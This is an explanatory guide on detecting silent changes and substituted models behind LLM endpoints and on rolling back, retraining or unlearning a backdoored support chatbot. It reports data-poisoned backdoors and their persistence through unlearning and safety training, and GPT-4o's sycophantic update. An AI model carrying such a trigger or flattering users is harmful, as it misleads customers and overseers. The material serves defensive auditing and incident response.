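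On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT had an AUC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, cost about 30 times as much, $67 a year, and had an AUC of 0.88. B3IT's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. Its cost isn't directly comparable with the $0.14 for logprob tracking, because the $2.20 pays for 15 requests an hour and the $0.14 pays for one request an hour.

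The researchers then searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models from 34 providers. They found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 candidate prompts, and on 76% with 2,000. Border inputs for one model were no more likely than other prompts to work on a different model, so the firm would have to search again for each model it rents.

In a separate trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One occurred on 29 January 2026, when Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a model with twice as many weights. Together AI published the change in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept using the old name and received answers from the new model.

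### Comparing scores or whole answers

The small tests are cheap because they look only at the first token, but neither shows whether the translations have become worse. The firm can check this by repeating a benchmark, ideally one made from its own work, though running one often is expensive. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark can also miss changes that don't affect its score, such as a different tone.

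Model equality testing compares whole answers without marking them right or wrong. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. Suppose the reference model writes "cat" and "car", and the endpoint writes "dog" and "dot":

- The two reference answers match in 2 positions.
- The endpoint's two answers also match in 2.
- Of the four pairs that mix the two sources, only "cat" and "dot" match anywhere, in 1 position. The average is 0.25.

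The test adds the first two numbers and subtracts twice the third, giving 2 + 2 − 0.5 = 3.5. If both sources were the same model, the result would be close to zero on average. The firm can get a p-value by shuffling the answers and splitting them into two groups again, as in logprob tracking.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served four Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven of them differed from Meta's released weights, some by about as much as a different model would. Each audit cost less than $1. Those results are old and provide little evidence about the same providers today, but the method is still useful when the firm has a trusted copy of an open-weight model and wants to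 compare full answers.

A firm could run a cheap first-token test every hour and its own benchmark every month, and repeat the benchmark whenever the hourly test raises an alarm.

### Why hourly tests need a stricter threshold

If the firm tests every hour, it runs 8,760 tests a year. If it raises an alarm whenever the p-value is below 1%, it can expect about 88 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.01) from a model that never changes. If real changes happen 0.86 times a year, as on the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored, only about 1% of the alarms would be real, and staff would soon ignore them.

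*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems that monitor the quality of language models' answers. The common practice of repeating a test at the 5% significance level after every new observation raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. A p-value limit of 1 in 8,760, or about 0.011%, reduces the expected number of false alarms to one a year. The sample must be large enough for the p-value to get that low, which in logprob tracking takes at least nine responses on each side.

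The firm can also confirm each alarm with a second test. If both tests use a 1% threshold and are independent, an unchanged model fails both in one hour out of 10,000, or about 0.88 times a year. Nearly half the confirmed alarms would then be real.

But the second test must use new responses. If the firm collects one response an hour and tests the latest 24 each time, consecutive tests share 23 responses, and whatever caused the first false alarm will probably cause another. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) explains that this overlap is also why standard corrections for repeated testing don't apply directly, and sets thresholds by simulation instead. An unusual reference sample can also cause repeated false alarms, because every later test compares against it, so the reference should be much larger than the samples used for routine checks.

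*Who Drifted* recommends a test designed for continuous use. It works like a series of fair bets that the model has changed. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the winnings ever reach 100 times the first stake is at most 1%, so the firm can check the total every hour and raise an alarm when it reaches that level.

All these remedies delay detecting some real changes. For translations, a day's delay is probably worth accepting to avoid dozens of false alarms.

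### Audits of substituted models

In 2026 several teams looked for providers that charge for one model and serve another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service isn't available. They found 17 of these resellers used in 187 academic papers, and tested eight models at each of three of the resellers.

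Of the 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares an endpoint's answers to selected questions with the answers of known models. In a trial where the researchers knew each endpoint's model, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, so error alone is unlikely to explain 11 failures. Model equality testing had a similar false-alarm rate in that trial, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of substitutions.

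The fingerprint is less reliable for identifying which model replaced the original. At two resellers, the fingerprint of the model sold as "GPT-5" matched GLM-4-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights. Yet the resellers' models scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. A model that small is very unlikely to do so well, so the resellers may have been using something else.

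A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee good answers. Gemini-2.5-flash's fingerprint matched at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through them, compared with 83.8% through Google. The researchers suspect that the resellers had reduced how much the model reasoned before answering. A higher price didn't predict better accuracy.

These resellers operate outside official channels, and the team chose three popular ones, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often established providers would fail. It does show that an endpoint's model name is weak evidence of which model the endpoint serves.

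#### Replacing only some of the answers

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sends one request in ten there, three test requests have a 73% chance of all reaching the genuine model.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random numbers, because each model has its own biases when it tries to be random. For pairs of models with clearly different habits, the number of requests needed roughly doubled each time the substituted share halved:

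| Share of requests sent to the substitute | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | About 8 |
| 20% | About 16 |
| 10% | About 32 |
| 5% | About 64 |

A version with a fixed limit on false alarms was less efficient. With 80 requests, it detected 85% of cases in which the substitute answered 30% of the time. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related, because their answers were too similar.

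*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary prompts and measures each answer's surprisal, or how improbable the answer is under a trusted copy of the advertised model. Suppose a short answer has a total surprisal of 34, when the copy's own answers would average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is (34 − 20) / 4 = 3.5, and the method counts any answer scoring above 3 as suspicious.

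An honest provider may use a higher temperature, which makes all its answers more surprising. The method therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores balance out around zero. It then counts the suspicious scores and compares the count with a limit based on 16 to 19 legitimate ways of running the model.

When a substitute model answered one in ten of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test set-up. Model equality testing detected no substitutions in the two set-ups used to compare the methods, after it was adjusted for the same legitimate settings. Each audit cost less than $0.16 in fees.

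The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. In one combination, the method detected at most 7% of cases even when the old release answered a quarter of the requests. A dishonest provider could choose such a substitute, though it might not save much money if the old release is the same size.

### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that something affecting the answers has changed, but doesn't identify the change. Honest providers run the same model differently. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that served the same open-weight model, their test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantisation and differences in software. Mei and colleagues' method wrongly flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits until they allowed for a common setting that discourages repeated words.

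After an alarm, the firm can check the provider's changelog and then repeat its January tests. If the translations are as good as before, it can record the change and take a new reference sample. If they are worse, it has a reason to complain or switch providers, whatever the cause. It should also keep the old reference, because if a provider moves traffic to a new model over several weeks, the answers may never differ much from one day to the next, but a comparison with January would still reveal the total change.

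### Changes that don't raise an alarm

First-token tests miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. A provider could also recognise a repeated prompt like "x" and send it to the original model. The firm can make its tests harder to recognise by varying the prompts. In Chauvin and colleagues' tests, the choice of prompt changed the AUC by only about one percentage point.

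Faults that affect few requests are also hard to detect because random tests can miss them, just as they miss rare triggers. In 2025, some of Anthropic's servers gave worse answers for weeks before anyone found the cause.

If somebody fine-tunes a backdoor into the served model after the firm has taken its reference, a sensitive test may detect it, because such training often changes the answers to ordinary prompts too. But if the provider's software replaces answers only when a message contains a certain part number, every other prompt gives the same result as before.

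These tests also don't detect a fault that was already in the model when the reference sample was taken. If a shop takes its reference sample from version 7 of the firm's support chatbot, which has the backdoor, its tests that month should still pass. The update to version 8 would probably raise an alarm, but so would a harmless update, and the shop's new reference would come from a model with the same backdoor.

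## Finding the faulty change and restoring an earlier version

In month 12, a customer tells the imaginary firm that its chatbot gave her a fraudster's phone number when she asked about a spare part. The firm has twelve snapshots and could quickly restore any of them, but it doesn't yet know which are safe or whether the model is the cause.

It should work in this order:

1. Save the evidence, including the customer's full prompt and answer, the live settings, the logs and a copy of the knowledge store.
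2. Compare the hashes of the files, and of the weights in memory, with the record.
3. Find out whether the fault is in the model, the prompt or the serving software.
4. Find the first version that has the fault.
5. Choose a version to restore.
6. Restore its whole snapshot.
7. Confirm the result by hash and by behaviour.
8. Release it to a growing share of customers.
9. Trace what the bad versions affected.

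Restarting the servers erases any flipped bit or malicious program in memory, so the firm can take one server out of traffic and leave it running for investigators. Meanwhile, a simple filter that blocks the fraudster's number in outgoing answers protects customers from this particular fraud.

If a hash differs from the recorded one, reloading the verified copy repairs the damage. Here all the hashes match, so the fault arose before the firm saved version 12, or it lies in something the hashes don't cover.

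### Is the model at fault?

The firm can find the fault by changing one thing at a time. It loads version 12 exactly as recorded on a clean machine and sends the customer's question several times, because sampling is random. If the false number never appears, the live system probably differs from the record. If it does appear, the fault is in the snapshot, so the firm runs version 12's weights with version 6's prompt and documents, then the reverse. If the number appears only with version 12's weights, it came from training.

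Skipping this step can make the rollback useless, as two incidents at Anthropic show. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three serving bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025. One began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Some users were affected much more often than these averages suggest, because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server.

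A configuration error on 25 August sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer could contain a Thai word. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed an old compiler bug that could drop the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until the engineers removed the workaround, thinking they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug could appear or disappear depending on the batch size and whether debugging tools were on.

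Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read.

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported worse answers again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product:

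- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce long waits.
- On 26 March, it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made the code do this on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive.
- On 16 April, it added length limits to the system prompt.

The API, which gives developers direct access to the models, was unaffected. If a model fails in one product but the same weights work normally in another, the fault is probably in the first product.

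The session bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. The length limits had also passed weeks of internal testing. Engineers discovered the limits' effect by removing lines from the prompt and running a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

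OpenAI's incident in April 2025 was a fault in the model itself. An update to GPT-4o made it sycophantic, so it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users were due to follow later on 29 April.

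The tests had looked good here too. A small group of users who tried the update liked it, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or withdrawn | Would older weights have cured it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Fix released from 4 September | No |
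| Anthropic: error in token generation | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | No |
| Anthropic: compiler bug | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | No |
| Anthropic: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | No |
| Anthropic: reasoning cleared on every turn | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | No |
| Anthropic: length limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | No |
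| OpenAI: sycophantic GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | Rollback from 28 April | Yes |

Restoring old weights would have put an older model behind the same faulty router or given it the same harmful prompt. Engineers fixed several of the Anthropic faults by rolling back a configuration, some code or a line of text. The firm therefore also needs a version history for its routing and server settings, which a snapshot of one model may not include.

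### Finding the first bad version in four tests

Suppose the clean-machine test shows that version 12's weights produce the false number. The firm now has to find out which version did so first. Working backwards one version at a time would take six tests to reach version 6. Halving the range each time is quicker:

1. Version 6 passes, so the first bad version is between 7 and 12.
2. Version 9 fails, which leaves 7, 8 and 9.
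3. Version 8 fails, which leaves 7 and 8.
4. Version 7 fails, so the fault entered with version 7.

Twelve versions need at most 4 tests, and 1,000 versions would need at most 10.

A single wrong result sends the search into the wrong half, and later tests can't correct the error. If each test is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all four are right is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Running each test three times and taking the majority raises each result's accuracy to 97.2% (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The chance that all four are right then rises to about 89%, or about 97% with five runs per test. This works only if the errors are independent. Sending the same prompt three times at temperature zero would mostly repeat the same mistake, so the firm should vary the wording.

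Running four tests three times each takes twelve runs, which is enough to test every version once instead. The single tests would be less reliable for finding the exact boundary, because one wrong result at version 6 or 7 would move it. But they could reveal a fault that disappears and comes back, which halving assumes can't happen.

A majority vote is the wrong rule for a fault that appears only occasionally. If version 7 gives the fraudster's number in one out of five answers about the spare part, it will pass a best-of-three vote about 90% of the time. A clean version would almost never produce that number, so one bad answer is enough to fail a version. Before passing a version, the firm needs 21 good answers in a row, which brings the chance of missing a fault this frequent below 1%.

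Finding the faulty version requires a test that reveals the fault. Suppose the firm had heard only that the chatbot "gives bad advice", and tested each version on ordinary questions. Versions 6, 9 and 11 would all pass. Because the search starts from the assumption that version 12 is bad, it would identify version 12 as the first bad version. The firm would then restore version 11, which has the same backdoor.

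The firm should therefore run the test on version 12 before starting the search, and start only once it has a test that version 12 fails. The best source of such a test is the exact prompt behind a complaint. If no such prompt exists, comparing each version's weights or output probabilities with those of the version before it may suggest a trigger to try.

Even a good test can miss a fault in a base model. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor during a model's first round of training, but the backdoor rarely worked straight afterwards because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test prompts. It emerged during the first stage of clean fine-tuning. Someone searching that history for the faulty change could therefore pass the base model and wrongly identify the first harmless update as the source.

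A search between versions also shows only which update introduced the fault, not which change within the update caused it. OpenAI initially assessed that several changes to GPT-4o's training had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. Testing the changes one at a time would miss such a combination. In such cases it is better to withdraw the whole update first and study its parts afterwards.

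### Putting version 6 back

Version 6 is the latest version that passes, but the fraudster may have planted a few trial conversations before month 7. The firm should search the earlier data for the telephone number and compare version 6 with version 5. If it finds anything suspicious, going back one more month would do little harm compared with restoring the fault.

The weights, tokenizer, prompt and settings should all come from the same snapshot, because nobody has tested version 6's weights with version 12's prompt. But restoring the whole snapshot also brings back the old delivery charges and serving software without the latest security patches.

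The firm can first restore version 6 exactly on a test machine, check every hash and repeat the evaluations from month 6. The wording of the answers will vary, but the scores should be close to the recorded ones. The firm then adds the security patches and current charges one at a time, repeating the tests after each. It saves the result as version 13, with version 6 as the parent and a note explaining why.

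Version 13 also has to pass the test that version 12 failed. Hashes can show that the firm restored the files it intended to, but only this test shows that it chose the right ones.

Normally the firm would give a new version to 1% of customers, watch for a few days and then expand. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic promised to roll out gradually any change that might make its models less capable, with "soak periods" in which the change stays at an early stage for a while. During a rollback, however, a slow release leaves most customers on the bad version, so the firm should move faster than usual and keep its filter on until the last server has switched. OpenAI's change to the system prompt served the same purpose as the filter while its full rollback was under way.

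### What the rollback leaves behind

Following the lineage from version 7 gives the firm a list of affected models, versions 7 to 12. The false number may also have spread to places that aren't model versions:

| Item | How the fault survives | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Search index or knowledge store | It contains summaries of bad answers, which version 13 may repeat | Remove entries based on those answers and rebuild the index |
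| Stored answers to common questions | The server sends an old answer without running the model | Delete them |
| Cached attention data | It came from version 12's weights and doesn't fit version 13's | Delete it |
| A smaller model distilled from version 9 | It learned the number from version 9's answers | Retrain it on clean answers |
| A fine-tuned copy of version 10 for another department | It inherited version 10's weights | Withdraw it and rebuild it from version 6 |
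| Reference samples for monitoring | They treat a bad version's behaviour as normal | Collect new ones |

The knowledge store is the easiest part to overlook. If the restored chatbot reads the false number in a stored document and repeats it, the firm may wrongly conclude that version 6 has the backdoor too. Running the same weights with an empty store would show whether the number comes from the weights or the store.

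The firm also has to search its saved conversations for the number and warn the customers who received it.

Sometimes the firm has no clean version to restore. A firm that kept only versions 9 to 12 would have to go back to the base model. If the base model is the source, every snapshot has the fault. More clean training may not help, since the strongest backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted worked about as often after three stages of clean training as after one. The firm would then need a different base model or a way to repair this one.

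Even a successful rollback discards six months of legitimate improvements. The firm can restore simple facts, such as delivery charges, through the prompt or the knowledge store. Skills that the model learned from thousands of conversations, such as diagnosing faults in a new product, will return only with more training.

### Keeping withdrawn versions out of service

Version 7's signature is still valid, so an intruder or a hurried engineer could put that version back into service. The server has to check both who signed the version and whether the firm still approves it.

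A server can check a list of withdrawn versions, but an intruder who blocks updates to the list can keep the server using an old copy. A safer design uses a short signed statement that names the approved version and expires after a day. A server that can't get a new statement raises an alarm and won't load another model.

Each server could also refuse any version number lower than the highest one it has accepted. This rule would block version 6 along with the bad versions, which is another reason to release the restored system as version 13. Once a server had accepted version 13, it would reject versions 7 to 12.

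The firm should keep the bad versions in storage that the serving system can't read. Investigators need them to test new detectors, and they may be the only evidence of what customers received.

### Retraining from version 6

To recover the lost improvements, the firm can start from version 6 and repeat the updates for months 7 to 12 after removing the poisoned data, including any later answers that repeat the number. This requires training on up to 120,000 conversations.

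Retraining removes the effects of poisoned data only if the firm finds enough of that data. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* by altering 1% of the images used to train image classifiers. The harmful effect remained even after they deleted 80% of the altered images and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, deleting 80% would leave only 100 altered ones.

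Retraining is usually the gold standard for removing data from a model, but *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that it loses that status when some of the bad data is unidentified. Discarding everything from the accounts and suppliers involved is therefore safer than discarding only the conversations that look wrong. Missing a few bad examples might do no harm, since a language model may need more examples to learn a complicated behaviour than an image classifier needs to learn a backdoor, but it would be unwise for the firm to count on this.

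The retrained model is a new version, so it needs the same checks as any other update before release, including a comparison with version 6.

### Unlearning the poison

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights to remove the effect of particular training data, without repeating the training. If it worked reliably, the firm could repair version 12 and keep all its improvements.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under favourable conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. They used an image classifier and a 355-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model. No method removed every kind of poison, and none matched retraining.

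The results depended heavily on the kind of attack. In one test, poison meant to lower an image classifier's overall accuracy left it at 81.67%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised this to 87.71%, compared with 89.24% for retraining. But the same simple method usually failed against attacks on chosen inputs. Another method, gradient ascent, reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

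Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps. Poisoned examples also move the weights in directions that clean examples hardly affect, which would explain why more clean training often leaves a backdoor in place.

A later evaluation, *MUBox* (2025), also found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the model's owner had identified the poisoned data.

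#### How a trigger can move to another wrong answer

Gradient ascent is the simplest kind of unlearning. It does the opposite of ordinary training, adjusting the weights to make an example's recorded answer less likely. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains why this can fail for models that sort text into categories.

Suppose a trigger makes a model label a world-news article as sport, with probabilities of 90% for sport, 8% for business and 2% for world news. A step of gradient ascent lowers the score for sport by 0.10 (1 minus 0.90) and raises each other score by that category's probability, so business gains 0.08 and world news only 0.02. After enough steps, the trigger no longer produces "sport", but it may produce "business", which is also wrong. The repair would still pass a test that checked only for the attacker's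 chosen label.

An alternative unlearning method trains the model to give the same output with and without the trigger. It was tested against the strongest of three other unlearning methods in 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. In 30 of them, its accuracy on inputs with the trigger was closer to that of a cleanly retrained model.

In the worst case, though, accuracy on those inputs was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% after retraining. That attack used an unusual sentence structure as its trigger, which is harder to isolate than a rare word. The tests covered only sorting text into categories, so they don't show whether the method would stop a chatbot from giving out a telephone number.

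#### If the trigger is unknown

Most unlearning methods need either the trigger or some poisoned examples. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) measured how much an accurate trigger matters. Its method trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger, then uses that trigger for unlearning. This reduced the attack success rate to between 0% and 5.1% on five backdoored models. With triggers from a standard search method, the rate stayed between 36% and 100%.

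The imaginary firm knows about the spare-part number, but the fraudster may have planted other triggers. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found that removing one backdoor can suppress others. They planted up to eight backdoors in each of several language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. Training for a similar period on clean text alone left the backdoors working.

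They suggest that a defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an attacker's backdoor too. The idea is clever but poorly suited to the firm's problem. The backdoors most resistant to this method made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and still worked nearly 100% of the time after the team removed other types. A fixed telephone number seems closer to this than to a change of language. All the triggers were also made up of three unusual words, so the models may only have learned to ignore such phrases.

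#### Side effects and relapses

Unlearning can also damage a sound model. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight backdoor-removal methods on image classifiers whose training data included at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor. Seven of the methods reduced accuracy, by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. One method lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when it used 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points when it used all of it. The firm therefore shouldn't run such a method on version 6 as a precaution.

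Published figures for the accuracy lost in removing a backdoor can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues found that the models in a popular benchmark were not fully trained for three of its sixteen attacks. Some removal methods completed that training as a side effect, so they appeared to remove the backdoor and improve accuracy at the same time.

A repair may not last, either. According to *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), fine-tuning a model on unrelated data can restore information it had supposedly unlearned. That work concerns facts and concepts, not backdoors, but the risk matters to a firm that fine-tunes every month. After unlearning, the firm would have to repeat the trigger test on every later version.

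The main attraction of unlearning is speed. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) describes a method that changes only an adapter and gives more weight to the examples that matter most to the unwanted behaviour. In one test on Llama-3-8B, it was 77 times faster than retraining an adapter on clean data. It also suppressed the poison better than three other unlearning methods.

Zhao and colleagues designed it for cases where the full training data is no longer available. The imaginary firm has its data and already runs a training job every month, so saving a few hours is a weak reason to accept a less certain repair.

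### Further safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and prefer acceptable answers. It is an appealing remedy for backdoors because it can be used without knowing the trigger, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Bouger and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors can survive standard safety training.

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoned fine-tuning data gave models a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The models were then trained on clean data with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, answers to prompts with and without the trigger received similar scores, which indicates that the backdoor no longer worked.

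Hu and colleagues used the same method, with safety data from the same public collection, and it hardly affected their backdoor. One likely reason is that the data taught models how to respond to harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that removes refusals but has little to do with one that runs an attacker's command. The two backdoors also entered at different stages of training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

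The fraudster's backdoor gives a wrong telephone number in reply to a harmless question. General safety training is unlikely to include that situation.

| Method | What the firm needs | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from version 6 | A clean snapshot and cleaned data | The standard against which researchers judge other methods | Missed poison can recreate the backdoor |
| Unlearning | The trigger or poisoned examples | Attack success of 0% to 5.1% with accurate triggers, 36% to 100% with poor ones | The trigger may move, or the fault may return |
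| Further safety training | Clean examples of good and bad answers | Worked in one recent study and failed in another | The training may not touch the hidden behaviour |

For the imaginary firm, retraining from version 6 is the best choice. It has the snapshot and the data, and six small updates take far less compute than training a base model. Unlearning makes more sense when the poison is in a base model that the firm can't retrain or replace. After unlearning, the firm should still test the repaired model with the known trigger and variations of it, and check for wrong answers other than the one the attacker chose.
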